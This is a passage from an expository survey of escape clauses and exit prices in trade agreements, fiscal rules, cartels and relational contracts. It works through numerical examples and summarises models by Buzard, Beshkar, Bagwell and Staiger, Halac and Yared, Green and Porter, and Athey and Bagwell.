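The model also assumes that shocks are independent from one period to the next, so a government in trouble today expects an ordinary future and is willing to pay. A party that knows its emergency will never end defects instead. If it stays, it pays 5 in every period and receives a service worth 5.4 on average, since its partner suspends in one period out of ten. The future gains of 0.4 per period are worth 3.6 today when δ is 0.9, which is less than the 5 it has to pay now.

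A lower price does not help, because the partner then suspends more often, which makes its service worth less. No price would keep this party in the agreement. An escape clause suits temporary trouble, and the parties need other terms, such as renegotiation, to handle a lasting change.

### Pressure that responds to the clause

Rosendorff and Milner treat political pressure on a government as an outside shock. Kristy Buzard objects that much of it comes from lobbies, which know what the escape clause says. In Buzard (2014), *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Agreements*, pressure depends on both an outside shock s and lobbying effort e. A lobby for the industry that competes with imports chooses e to maximise the industry's profits less the cost of lobbying.

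Suppose the clause allows a higher tariff when pressure on the government reaches a certain level. A large shock creates that much pressure, and the government uses the clause as the negotiators intended. After a small shock, the lobby has a reason to supply the missing pressure itself. If doing so is always worthwhile for the lobby, the government can always use the clause, and the lower ceiling for normal times never applies.

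Truthful reporting does not solve the problem, because the government really is under heavy pressure. A price paid to the trading partner does not deter the lobby directly either, because the lobby gets the benefit of the tariff while the rest of the population pays. In the worked example, suppose a group within each party could always push the temptation just above 5. Both parties would then suspend in every period and burn 5 each time, which is worse than having no agreement.

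A price can restrain a lobby to some extent. The lobby has to push the government until suspending is worth more than p, and because Buzard assumes that extra effort has diminishing returns, a higher price makes this harder. Her strongest result applies when the lobby would choose to create more pressure than even the largest shock does. A waiting period works better, because the industry loses access to protection in the meantime.

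A later version, *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* (Buzard 2020), uses this to explain why the WTO allows safeguards, its version of the escape clause, only when measurable economic conditions are met. A lobby can create political pressure much more easily than it can create a surge of imports. The drawback is that the clause then gives relief from economic shocks but not from purely political ones, which may be one reason governments seldom use it.

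Whether governments would object to the extra lobbying depends on their objectives. In the standard formula, a government's welfare rises with γ whatever the reason for the increase, so it would welcome as much pressure as possible. Buzard changes the formula, in the 2020 version by subtracting the lobby's costs, so governments may want an agreement that restrains lobbying. The case against a politically triggered clause is therefore stronger when negotiators want to restrain their lobbies than when they welcome the support.

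Lobbies also weaken the case for ending an agreement permanently after a defection. Permanent punishment deters the government, but the lobby benefits from the high tariffs that come with it. Buzard finds that a more patient lobby will work harder to break an agreement, so patience, which makes cooperation easier in Rosendorff and Milner's model, can make it harder in hers. In *Self-enforcing Trade Agreements and Lobbying*, she concludes that the punishment should last long enough to deter the government but be short enough that the lobby has little to gain from it.

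A well-chosen exit price makes short punishments practical. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a price of 5, a party that loses the agreement for three periods gives up 2.65 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 6.5. This is more than the price, so a party in an emergency would rather pay than be punished. The rigid promise fails at the same discount factor even when the punishment lasts forever.

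## Should the price be destroyed or paid to the injured party?

In the worked example, destroying a price of 5 in every emergency costs the parties an average of 0.5 per period. If the suspending party paid that money to its partner instead, nothing would be lost. Payment is better than destruction when it is possible and the parties know the harm. Much of the literature deals with cases in which one of those conditions fails.

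### Paying for the harm

Suppose a party that suspends must pay its partner 6, the harm it causes. It will suspend only when θ exceeds 6, which is exactly when suspension makes the two parties better off in total. The payment moves money between them without changing the total, so the joint gain reaches its maximum of 1.9.

Lawyers call this rule expectation damages, because it leaves the injured party as well off as if the other had kept its promise. Beshkar (2010), in *Optimal remedies in international trade agreements*, cites the legal scholars Schwartz and Sykes, who argue that such damages deter inefficient breach because a party will pay them only if it gains more from the breach than its partner loses.

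Let h be the harm, with F and f again the distribution and density of temptations. Raising a compensatory price slightly changes the joint gain at the rate

(h − p) × f(p).

This is positive when the price is below h and negative when it is above h, so the best price is h, however the temptations are distributed. Negotiators therefore need to know only the harm to set the best compensatory price, whereas the best burned price depends on how often temptations of each size arise.

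A compensatory price can also be slightly wrong without reducing the agreement's value. In the worked example, any such price between 5 and 20 yields 1.9, since no temptation falls in that range. With δ at 0.9, the limit K on what a party will pay to stay in the agreement rises from 14.9 to about 23.5, because the agreement is worth more.

### When burning is worthwhile

Parties who cannot pay each other have to choose between a burned price, a ban on suspension and free exit. As in the calculation that gave a price of 5, raising a burned price is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents, h × f(p), exceeds the extra waste, 1 − F(p). Dividing both by h × (1 − F(p)) turns this condition into

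f(p) / (1 − F(p)) > 1/h.

The left side is the hazard rate, which measures how densely temptations cluster at p among those that are at least p. When it is high, a small increase in the price deters many of the remaining suspensions.

For many common distributions, including the uniform, the hazard rate rises with p, so an intermediate burned price is never best. If the hazard rate starts below 1/h, raising the price does net harm at first and net good later, so the parties should either leave exit free or raise the price until nobody suspends. An intermediate price can be best only if the hazard rate starts above 1/h and then falls below it, which happens when most temptations are modest and a few are very large.

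Suppose that θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 and the harm is still 6. The joint gain per period is then:

| Exit price | Burned | Paid to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (free exit) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 10 (a ban) | 0 | 0 |

A burned price of 4 is the worst choice. It stops 40 percent of suspensions, but these were the least valuable to the suspender, and each remaining suspension destroys 4 in addition to harming the partner. Every burned price below 10 does worse than a ban. A price can beat the ban only if the partner receives more than 60 percent of it.

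The general comparison with a ban follows from writing the joint gain as

(1 − F(p)) × (average of θ − p among those who suspend − h).

A burned price beats a rigid promise only if the parties that still suspend gain more, after paying, than their partners lose. At a price of 5 in the worked example, they gain 20 on average and their partners lose 6. If emergencies were worth only 10 on average, they would gain 5, and the clause would leave the parties 0.1 worse off than the rigid promise. A compensatory price would still leave them 0.4 better off. Emergencies must be worth more than 11 on average to justify a burned price of 5, but only more than 6 to justify compensation.

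Emergencies must also be rare for the burned price to beat free exit. If they occurred in more than about 41 percent of periods, free exit would be better, because the parties would lose more by destroying the price in emergencies than they would gain by deterring ordinary suspensions.

Amador and Bagwell pointed out in their 2013 paper on tariff caps that, in a repeated relationship, burning a price can represent a punishment that both sides suffer, such as a temporary breakdown of cooperation, so no one has to destroy goods or money. This reduces the joint gain further. If each party in the worked example lost 5 whenever one of them suspended, the joint gain would be 0.1 × (25 − 6 − 10) = 0.9. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell 2020) sets out conditions under which the best contract does include burning.

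### Budget rules that governments break on purpose

Penalties for breaking a budget rule usually hurt citizens as well as the government. Halac and Yared (2022) report in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* that 92 countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, and that governments comply only about half the time. Some penalties are formal sanctions, and others come from financial markets. In the European Union, countries that break the rules pay on average 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more to borrow.

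The government has the same private needs and the same bias as in the authors' earlier model, but society cannot simply forbid a deficit. It can only threaten a penalty, which has a maximum size and which society also suffers. For a government with need θ that borrows b and incurs a penalty p, welfare is

- for society: θU(b) + δ(V(b) − p)
- for the government: θU(b) + βδ(V(b) − p)

where U is the benefit of spending now, V the value of the future after borrowing b, and β, which is below 1, the government's bias towards the present.

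Halac and Yared find that, under a condition on the distribution of needs, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest possible penalty for any breach. Governments with low needs borrow what they like, those with higher needs borrow up to the limit, and those with the highest needs may break the limit and take the penalty. Halac and Yared note that one can regard this as a rule with an escape clause.

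Society can avoid penalties by setting a limit loose enough that every government will respect it, or it can set a tighter limit that disciplines most governments but that some will break. Setting a limit that some will break is better only if the available penalties are weak and high needs are relatively unlikely. Strong penalties would make every government respect even a tight limit, whereas under weak penalties a limit that nobody would break has to be very loose.

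How unlikely high needs must be depends on the bias. Among the highest needs, the density f has to fall fast enough that

θf′(θ)/f(θ) < −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

If β is 0.5, the density must fall by more than 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in need. If need is evenly spread, this condition never holds, so society should choose a limit that nobody breaks. An even spread also rules out costly exit when the price is destroyed.

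Halac and Yared find that the penalty should be either zero or the maximum, but their proof does not cover the worked example, where the burned price of 5 is neither. The proof relies on the government being able to borrow slightly more or less, whereas a party in the example can only provide the service or suspend it. When borrowing can be adjusted, society can raise the penalty and let the governments that pay it borrow more, so that those with the greatest need are no worse off, while those that were only just willing to breach go back to obeying the limit. Halac and Yared also cite examples by Ambrus and Egorov in which intermediate penalties are best because borrowing has reached the end of its possible range.

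The model suggests that the deficit limit should be tighter when penalties are stronger, and that governments will still break it less often. The limit should be looser when society expects higher spending needs, because otherwise governments would be punished too often for breaking it. Breaches alone do not show that a rule has failed, and it is hard to tell from compliance figures whether governments are breaking good rules in real emergencies or ignoring bad ones.

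Halac and Yared remark that if the penalties hurt only the government, society could achieve the ideal outcome with penalties of intermediate size. Compensation has the same advantage, since it penalizes the deciding party without causing an overall loss.

Sometimes a party cannot pay even though payments are legal. Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, study an employer who can influence an employee through both pay and wasteful requirements. The employer is more likely to impose wasteful requirements when a floor under pay limits how much the employer can take away. A higher minimum wage can therefore lead to more of these requirements, leaving the employee no better off and the employer worse off. Wasteful requirements are also more likely when the employer cares more than the employee about which action the employee takes. Ambrus and Egorov think this may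 explain why large organisations have more bureaucracy.

### Retaliation as payment

Trade agreements do not normally require cash payments, so an injured government usually compensates itself by raising its own tariffs. This transfers something to the injured government, which gains from its tariff, but it also destroys trade that benefits both countries. Beshkar asks how much retaliation an agreement should allow when retaliation is the only form of payment.

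In his model each government faces either low or high political pressure to protect an industry, and only that government knows which. The agreement sets three tariffs: l for normal times, s for a government that claims high pressure, and r for its partner's retaliation. A government under low pressure must have no reason to lie. If u is what it gets from its own tariff and v what it gets when its partner's tariff falls on its exports, this requires

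u(s) + v(r) ≤ u(l) + v(l).

The higher the emergency tariff s, the more retaliation it takes to deter a false claim. Retaliation is wasteful, so the agreement should use only as much as it takes to keep governments honest. Beshkar proves that the best r is above l but below s, so retaliation should be less than proportional to the original suspension. The emergency tariff should also be lower than it would be if everybody could observe the pressure, because a higher one would need more retaliation.

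Bagwell and Staiger's tariff formulas illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the political pressure parameter γ is 1 in normal times and 1.2 under pressure, so the efficient tariffs are 0 and 0.040. In Beshkar's scheme, the best agreement allows an emergency tariff of about 0.028 and retaliation of about 0.022, and it captures about 61 percent of the gain from using the efficient tariffs. If retaliation had to match the emergency tariff exactly, the best level for both would be about 0.019, and the agreement would capture about 49 percent of the gain.

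Matching retaliation exactly to the harm is nevertheless the usual rule, partly because it is simple. GATT allowed injured countries to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions". Beshkar shows that, where only matching retaliation is practical, governments should permit it with a probability below 1. He suggests that uncertain rulings by the WTO's dispute settlement system may make retaliation uncertain in this way, even if the tribunal has no information about whether the emergency is real.

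The worked example shows why full compensation through retaliation is a bad idea. Suppose that a party responds to a suspension by suspending its own service. This costs the first party 6 for each period but gives the retaliating party only 2.5 on average, if it is facing ordinary temptations. The remaining 3.5 is lost. Ignoring discounting, the options compare as follows:

| How the suspending party pays | Cost to it | Partner receives | Joint gain per period |
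|---|---|---|---|
| Cash equal to the harm | 6 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Partner withholds five-sixths of its service for a period | 5 | 2.1 | 1.61 |
| Partner withholds its whole service for a period | 6 | 2.5 | 1.55 |
| Burned price | 5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Partner withholds its service until it has recovered its loss | 14.4 | 6 | 1.06 |

Proportional retaliation is better than burning, and retaliation slightly below proportional is better still. Withholding the whole service five times out of six has the same effect. But if the partner insists on recovering its full loss, it must withhold its service for 2.4 periods, which does more damage than burning 5. This is why Beshkar opposes proposals to let WTO members retaliate more than proportionally.

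An injured government that is only partly compensated may think the agreement unfair. Beshkar replies that the agreement is worth the same to both governments before anyone knows who will face an emergency, and that over time each will sometimes be the one that suspends its commitments. This argument does not hold for a government that rarely faces political pressure, which gives more than it receives and may refuse to sign without concessions in some other agreement.

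Cash would be better if governments paid it. Limão and Saggi (2008), in *Tariff Retaliation versus Financial Compensation in the Enforcement of International Trade Agreements*, agree that fines compensate an injured country more efficiently than retaliatory tariffs. But they find that fines support no more cooperation than tariffs alone if threatening tariffs is the only way to make the offending country pay. In the worked example, too, a cash price of 6 requires a discount factor of at least 0.66, about the same as the 0.65 needed for a burned price of 5. Cash makes the agreement more valuable but does little to help impatient parties keep it.

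It is doubtful that retaliation works as a payment in practice. The legal scholar Vidigal argues against treating authorised WTO retaliation as equivalent to damages. Governments that win trade disputes seldom retaliate even when authorised to, and instead use the threat to make the other side comply or settle. The expected price may therefore be too low to deter false claims. In the worked example, a party that would lose a service worth 6 must expect to lose it at least five times out of six, or it will suspend in some ordinary periods.

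Nzelibe, in *The Credibility Imperative*, defends retaliation on different grounds. He argues that it may be the best way to enforce trade rules, because governments have little incentive to comply and other methods of enforcement are costly. Commentators generally regard retaliation as economically perverse, however, since a country punishes its partner by restricting trade.

### Who decides how much the harm was worth

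Compensation requires someone to estimate the harm, and the party that receives the money has a reason to exaggerate. If the injured party in the worked example could set the amount, it would ask for 20, the most that a party in the mildest emergency would pay. The joint gain would still be 1.9, but most of it would go to the injured party. When temptations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, exaggeration also reduces the joint gain, from 0.8 to 0.6. The injured party would ask for 8, so a party with a temptation of 7 would keep providing the service even though losing it would harm its partner by only 6.

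The same thing happens if a party must get its partner's permission before it suspends, and the partner can make a single offer. Legal theorists call an entitlement that others can take only with the holder's consent a property rule, and one that they can take by paying a set amount a liability rule. Maggi and Staiger (2009), in *Breach, Remedies and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements*, model the choice between the two in a trade agreement where governments can renegotiate and take disputes to a tribunal. They find that the better rule depends on economic conditions and on the cost of writing and changing contracts. Maggi and Staiger (2011) is a later version of the paper.

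A price agreed in advance prevents the injured party from exaggerating its harm afterward, but the parties must set it before they know the actual harm. Still, it encourages the injured party to limit the damage. Suppose a party could spend 0.2 per period on a backup that halves the harm from a suspension, from 6 to 3. Since its partner suspends in one period out of ten, the backup saves 0.3 per period and is worth buying. If the partner must repay the actual harm, the party has no reason to buy the backup, because the saving goes to the partner. If the partner must pay a fixed 6, the party keeps the saving.

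But a party that receives 6 and loses only 3 now profits from every suspension, and may try to provoke one by making the service harder to provide. Burning the price removes that motive, because the party always loses when its partner suspends, and it still has a reason to buy the backup. Negotiators who worry about provocation could get some of this advantage by setting the compensation at or slightly below the harm, since in the worked example a payment of 5 deters ordinary suspensions as well as 6.

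### When the fee changes how hard people work

An exit price also affects what the parties do before any emergency arises. Bozzoli and Pommey (2026), in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, study a project owner who hires a worker. After the worker has made an effort, the owner privately learns the value of another opportunity and can cancel the project to pursue it. Cancellation is permanent, unlike the suspensions discussed so far, but the owner faces a similar temptation. The contract can require the owner to pay the worker a liquidation fee on cancelling.

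The owner cannot see how hard the worker tries, so it has to offer a bonus for success, which the worker gets only if the project continues. If C is the expected bonus that would motivate a worker who was sure the project would continue, and φ is the probability that it does, the expected bonus if the project continues has to be C/φ. A higher chance of cancellation therefore makes effort more expensive. The bigger bonus also makes continuing less attractive to the owner, which further increases the chance of cancellation.

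The fee breaks this circle by making cancellation less attractive. It doesn't reward effort directly, because the worker receives it whether or not they worked hard. If the project is worth Y before paying the bonus, the owner continues as long as the other opportunity is worth less than

Y − C/φ + p.

Continuing is efficient whenever the opportunity is worth less than Y, so the efficient fee is p = C/φ. This equals the bonus the worker loses on average when the owner cancels, so the owner again pays for the harm.

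The owner usually prefers a different fee. It can't charge the worker for the right to receive a generous fee, because the worker cannot make payments, so part of any fee is simply a gift. In Bozzoli and Pommey's 2025 presentation of the model, the owner who sets a fee chooses the probability of continuing so that, at the value of the opportunity where it is indifferent,

(1 − F)/f = C/φ².

The left side is the inverse of the hazard rate, this time for the value of the owner's opportunity. If very valuable opportunities are unlikely enough and motivating the worker is expensive enough, the owner gives up the right to cancel. Otherwise the owner either sets a cancellation fee or, if the project's own value is enough to deter cancellation, keeps the right to cancel for free.

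Suppose that Y is 11, C is 2.5, and the opportunity has a constant hazard rate and an average value of 10. The owner sets a fee of about 0.9 and continues half the time. Under the efficient fee of 3.75, the owner would continue two-thirds of the time and be worse off by about 0.4, while the worker would be better off by about 0.8.

In Bozzoli and Pommey's model, owners of valuable projects cancel too often, while owners of weak ones may commit to continuing too often, because they need a high cancellation fee to convince the worker that the effort will be worthwhile. A legal minimum fee can correct the first problem completely but does nothing about the second. Bozzoli and Pommey argue for banning contracts that let the owner cancel for free on grounds of efficiency alone, since these always lead to too many cancellations. Their model assumes that the worker's effort doesn't affect the value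 of the owner's other opportunity. If a worker could make cancellation more likely by working badly, a generous fee might reward bad work.

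## Can an agreement hold by relaxing its terms when temptation rises?

An agreement needs a penalty for suspending obligations because only the suspending party knows how tempted it is. If both sides could see the temptation, the agreement could relax its terms when temptation is high, without a penalty. Enforcement would still be a problem, since a party will refuse to meet any obligation that is worse for it than losing the agreement.

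### How much an agreement can ask for

Suppose θ in the worked example is visible to both parties, and a party can withhold part of its service. As before, L is the value today of keeping the agreement alive. If the agreement requires a share q of the service, a party that withholds this share gains qθ. It complies as long as

qθ ≤ L,

so the most the agreement can require is the whole service when θ is below L, and a share of L/θ otherwise. If continuing is worth 12, a party tempted by 24 will provide half the service, and one tempted by 30 will provide 40 percent. Demanding more would end the agreement.

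The parties in the worked example would waive the whole service in emergencies, not just half, because suspending it then gains the suspender more than the 6 the partner loses. They would collect the full 1.9 per period without a price, and would need a discount factor of only about 0.61, enough to deter ordinary temptations.

Partial relief makes sense when the harm to the partner exceeds even the largest temptation. Suppose that harm were 31 instead of 6. The parties would then prefer a rigid promise, but that requires a δ of at least 0.53. If δ is only about 0.32, they can still keep an agreement that is worth 12 to continue and relaxes as described above. It requires full service in nine periods out of ten and, on average, a little under half the service in the other.

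### Tariffs that rise with trade

Bagwell and Staiger applied this reasoning to tariffs in *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1988, published 1990), well before their work on private political pressure. In their model, harvests or output vary from period to period, and both governments see T, the volume of trade that would flow if neither taxed it. The importing country can tax imports and the exporting country can tax exports, and either tax shifts the world price in favour of the country that imposes it. Free trade is always best for the two countries together.

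Suppose both charge a tax of τ, and let a be the amount by which a unit change in price alters supply or demand in each country. With linear supply and demand, a government that switches to the tax that suits it best gains

(T − 2aτ)² / 6a

in that period. Under free trade the gain is T²/6a, so doubling the volume of trade quadruples the temptation. Each government tolerates this temptation only if it does not exceed L, and the lowest tax that satisfies the condition is

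- τ = 0, if T is at most T_c
- τ = (T − T_c) / 2a, if T is above T_c

where T_c = √(6aL). Governments keep trade free up to a critical volume and then let tariffs rise with trade. A higher tariff reduces the volume on which a cheating government could profit, which brings the temptation back down to L. Trade still grows during a surge, but only half as fast as it would without the tariffs.

L itself depends on how often the agreement has to relax, so the two have to be worked out together. If T is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and cheating leads permanently to the tariffs that governments would set without cooperating, the formulas give:

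| Discount factor δ | Trade is free up to a volume of | Tariff at the largest volume, as a share of the uncooperative tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |

Impatience gradually weakens this agreement but destroys the rigid promise outright. If governments could make the harsher threat to stop trading altogether, a δ of 0.5 would be enough for free trade at every volume. Bagwell and Staiger doubt that anyone would believe this threat, since both countries would want to renegotiate. Temporary punishments work like permanent ones at a lower discount factor, so the agreement must allow more protection.

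An unusual surge raises tariffs more than a routine one. In an industry where trade is normally steady, losing cooperation would do relatively little harm, because the gains from free trade are greatest when volumes are large. This makes L smaller, which lowers the critical volume. Tariffs can also rise without a trade deficit. In Bagwell and Staiger's two-industry example, trade always balances, but tariffs rise and fall with its volume.

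If governments restrict quantities rather than taxing trade, the restriction starts abruptly. A slightly binding quota does not reduce the temptation to cheat, because a cheating government would set a much tighter one anyway. Once free trade is unsustainable, the cooperative quota therefore has to be substantially below the free-trade volume.

The model accounts for the way postwar governments kept ordinary tariffs low but restricted trade in particular industries when it surged. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that GATT's escape clause may have kept the whole system credible by permitting such restrictions. In their model, the partner accepts a higher tariff because refusing would lead to something worse, whereas in Rosendorff and Milner's, governments pay for the right to suspend their obligations.

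The result depends on trade surges being temporary. If high trade today means high trade for years, a government that cheats also loses more, because cooperation would end when it is most valuable. This could reverse the prediction if governments are patient enough, but Bagwell and Staiger think governments usually have short horizons.

The cause of the surge can also matter. Amin's *Imperfect Competition and the Theory of Managed Trade* (2003) considers industries with few firms, where prices exceed costs. A tariff in such industries has an extra benefit for the importing country because it expands production that firms were holding back. If imports surge because foreign production has become cheaper, competition narrows the gap between price and cost, and this benefit shrinks. When that effect outweighs the added gain from a tariff on more imports, the temptation to raise tariffs falls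 and governments can lower them during a surge. A surge caused by higher demand raises both benefits, so Bagwell and Staiger's prediction holds.

### Price wars in booms

Bagwell and Staiger's argument resembles an earlier one about cartels. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, study N firms that sell the same product and keep prices high without an enforceable contract. All of them see the state of demand before they set prices. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market and multiplies its profit by about N, so if each firm earns Π by cooperating, cheating brings an extra (N − 1)Π. The punishment is a permanent return to competition, which costs the cheat its future profits, L. The firms can therefore sustain a profit of at most

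Π = L / (N − 1)

each. When demand is weak, this limit exceeds the monopoly profit and does not matter. Once demand is strong enough for the limit to bind, the firms have to cut their price further with each increase in demand.

Suppose three firms would each earn 10 at the monopoly price in normal periods and 30 in a boom, which comes one period in ten, and the discount factor δ is 0.7. Cheating would gain a firm 20 in a normal period, which is less than the value of continued cooperation, but 60 in a boom, which is more. To keep the cartel together, the firms have to lower the boom price until each earns only about 11.9, although demand has tripled. The price cut isn't a punishment, since nobody has cheated, and the monopoly price returns when the boom ends.

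The prediction is less reliable when firms choose how much to produce instead of setting prices, because a boom does not always make cheating more attractive. If firms can only collude fully or compete fully, a boom produces a price war, because they cannot settle on an intermediate price.

Using annual American data from 1947 to 1981, Rotemberg and Saloner found that cement became cheaper relative to other goods when the economy grew faster. An extra percentage point of growth went with a fall of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 percent in its relative price. Economists had generally expected price wars in recessions, and cement was one of their standard examples. Rotemberg and Saloner also cite a study that found American carmakers' prices fitted a competitive model in the boom year of 1955 and a collusive one in 1954 and 1956. This evidence is suggestive, but the cement regressions leave out factors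 such as the industry's capacity, and three years of car prices are a small sample.

### A test on American tariffs

Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, carried out the first direct test of Bagwell and Staiger's predictions. They looked at the antidumping and safeguard tariffs that the United States introduced between 1997 and 2006. Their data cover imports from 49 countries in 283 manufacturing industries, a total of 82,341 combinations of country, industry and year. They estimated how the probability of a new tariff depends on three things:

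- **Import growth in the previous year.** The model predicts more tariffs after a surge.
- **How little supply and demand respond to price.** When foreign exporters keep selling at a lower price and domestic buyers keep buying at a higher one, a tariff gains more at the exporters' expense and distorts the home market less.
- **How much import growth usually varies.** The model predicts fewer tariffs in volatile industries, where surges are less unusual.

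All three predictions held. New antidumping tariffs are rare, with a probability of about 0.17 percent for an average observation. The table shows how this probability changes when each factor rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread.

| Factor | Antidumping tariffs only | Including safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Import growth | +35% | +22% |
| Unresponsive supply and demand | +88% | +106% |
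| Volatility of import growth | −76% | −75% |

These effects are at least as large as those of most political factors that earlier researchers had emphasised, such as industry concentration. The main results still held when the analysis included those factors.

But some of the findings are fragile. In a sample of America's ten largest trading partners, volatility no longer had a statistically significant effect when Bown and Crowley allowed errors to be related within countries and within industries. The steel industry accounts for 1.3 percent of the observations but 26.7 percent of the antidumping tariffs. Controlling separately for steel and chemicals cut the effect of unresponsive supply and demand to 22 percent.

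The effect of import growth is also weak evidence for this model. WTO rules allow these tariffs only when an industry has suffered injury, so officials who simply applied the rules would also impose more of them after a surge in imports. The other two predictions are more distinctive, but the checks weakened the evidence for them. The study also assumes that trading partners would retaliate only in the industry concerned, and it cannot show that the United States would have broken its commitments if it had been unable to raise tariffs. It does show that tariffs rise where the model predicts the greatest temptation, which is necessary for the theory to hold but not sufficient.

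### When nobody can tell who cheated

The agreements described so far relax smoothly because everyone sees the same surge or boom. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) drops that assumption. Its firms see the market price but not how much their rivals produce, and the price also depends on demand, which nobody observes. A low price may mean that demand was weak or that a rival secretly produced more.

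If the firms ignored low prices, they would all cheat. So they start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, even though in equilibrium no firm has cheated and the low price is always due to bad luck. Every firm loses profit in these wars, and none of that profit goes to another firm, but the threat of a war deters cheating.

When the parties can see each other's actions, they can threaten the harshest punishment without harm, because nobody ever has to carry it out. But if accidents can trigger a punishment, the parties suffer it regularly and should make it no longer than necessary.

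A simplified example illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose cooperation is worth g more to each party per period than having no agreement, and with probability x something goes wrong by accident. Cheating makes a failure certain. After any failure, cooperation stops for n periods. The agreement is then worth

v = g / (1 − δ(1 − x) − xδⁿ⁺¹),

and a party will not cheat if its gain is at most δ(1 − x)(1 − δⁿ)v. Let g be 2, x be 0.1, δ be 0.9 and the gain from cheating 4. A three-period punishment deters gains only up to about 3.5, so it is too short. Four periods deter gains up to 4.3, and the agreement is worth 15.3. Permanent punishment deters gains up to 8.5, far more than necessary, but the agreement is worth only 10.5 because the first accident ends it.

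George Downs and David Rocke make a related argument about trade treaties in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). Because governments cannot foresee how hard domestic interest groups will press them, Downs and Rocke argue that the punishment for violations should be heavy enough to make governments comply most of the time but light enough to let them break the agreement when the pressure is extreme. Weak enforcement may therefore be deliberate, and a limited punishment works much like an unwritten escape clause with a penalty for using it.

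Green and Porter's cartel theory predicts price wars after demand is unexpectedly weak, while Rotemberg and Saloner's predicts low prices when demand is strong. Robert Porter estimated when cooperation broke down in the American railroad cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. According to Rotemberg and Saloner, he found no sign that unexpectedly low demand was responsible. The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years from 1880 to 1886 in which the railroads carried the most grain.

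High shipments alone don't show that demand was strong, since a price war itself attracts freight. But two of those years had the largest harvests of the period, and in 1881 the competing lake route stayed closed longest, which suggests that demand for rail was strong. Still, seven annual figures cannot rule out that some wars began after a few bad weeks.

### Agreements that ignore private emergencies

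In Green and Porter's model, firms cannot see one another's actions. In the worked example, the parties can see actions but not the reasons for them. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2004), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, asked how far a cartel should respond to such private reasons. In their model, each firm privately learns its cost in every period, and then all firms set prices publicly. Customers buy from the firm with the lowest price, up to a maximum price r, and firms that tie for the lowest price share the market.

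The firms would earn the most in total if the one with the lowest costs made all the sales. But that firm would have to identify itself by charging less, which would tempt firms with higher costs to charge the same low price. The cartel can discourage this by setting that price very low or by following it with a price war, but both reduce its profits.

Athey and her co-authors show that this sacrifice cancels everything the cartel could gain. If prices always reveal costs, a firm with the highest possible cost never sells anything and earns nothing. A firm with a slightly lower cost can earn only slightly more, because otherwise the highest-cost firm would imitate it, and the same limit applies at each lower cost. Such schemes therefore earn the firms no more than ordinary competition would, even when the firms use price wars to support higher prices.

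Suppose there are two firms, costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and customers will pay up to 2. Expected profits per firm are:

| Arrangement | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|
| The cheaper firm always sells, at a price of 2 (requires visible costs) | 0.83 |
| Both always charge 2 and share the market | 0.75 |
| The best scheme in which prices reveal private costs | 0.17 |

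Charging a fixed price regardless of costs loses little efficiency and removes any reason for firms to lie about their costs. It is provably the best arrangement for patient firms if punishments fall on all firms equally and the distribution of costs is log-concave. Athey and Bagwell (2008), in *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks*, find that the result still holds when each firm's cost never changes.

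The condition on costs mirrors the rising hazard rate that rules out intermediate burned prices. The worked example violates it because no temptations fall between 5 and 20. An agreement should make no exception for private emergencies when temptations range gradually from ordinary to extreme, but it should when a wide gap separates emergencies from ordinary temptations.

Firms must also be patient to sustain rigid prices. In the example, a firm whose cost is 0 gains 1 by slightly undercutting its rival, and the agreement can deter this only if δ is at least 0.63. When δ is lower, Athey and colleagues find that a cartel may use an "escape clause" that lets firms with very low costs charge a lower price without retaliation. The cartel allows this because those firms would otherwise cheat, the same reason tariffs rise in Bagwell and Staiger's model. If demand also varies and firms can observe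 it, the cartel may need to permit these price cuts only when demand is high.

Cartels can do better if they can treat their members differently. In Athey and Bagwell (2001), *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, a firm with high costs gives up sales today and receives a larger share of the market later. If costs can take only a limited number of values and firms are patient enough, this achieves the highest possible joint profit. The transfer of future sales serves as a compensatory price and avoids the waste of a price war. But the firms must keep track of who is owed what, and Athey and Bagwell's 2004 paper suggests that only a few well-organised conspirators who communicate openly are likely to manage this.

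### Relationships that suffer and recover

Another drawback of fixed punishments is that they continue after the emergency has passed. Li and Matouschek (2013), in *Managing conflicts in relational contracts*, study a relationship in which cooperation can return sooner. A relational contract is a self-enforcing agreement. In their model, a manager employs a worker indefinitely, and only the manager knows how else she could use the money for the worker's pay in a given period.

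In the best contract, the manager and the worker have conflicts from time to time. During a conflict, the worker's effort and the firm's expected profit decline gradually, then recover all at once. The manager handles the conflict with a mixture of informal promises and formal commitments that changes as the conflict goes on. A shortage of cash limits how well she can do this.

The decline in effort penalizes the manager for not paying, which keeps the manager from claiming in every period that paying is too costly. The penalty is smaller for a short emergency than for a long one, although the worker never learns how serious the emergency was. By contrast, the four-period punishment in the earlier example is the same whether the accident was trivial or grave.

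## When is it worth checking whether an emergency is real?

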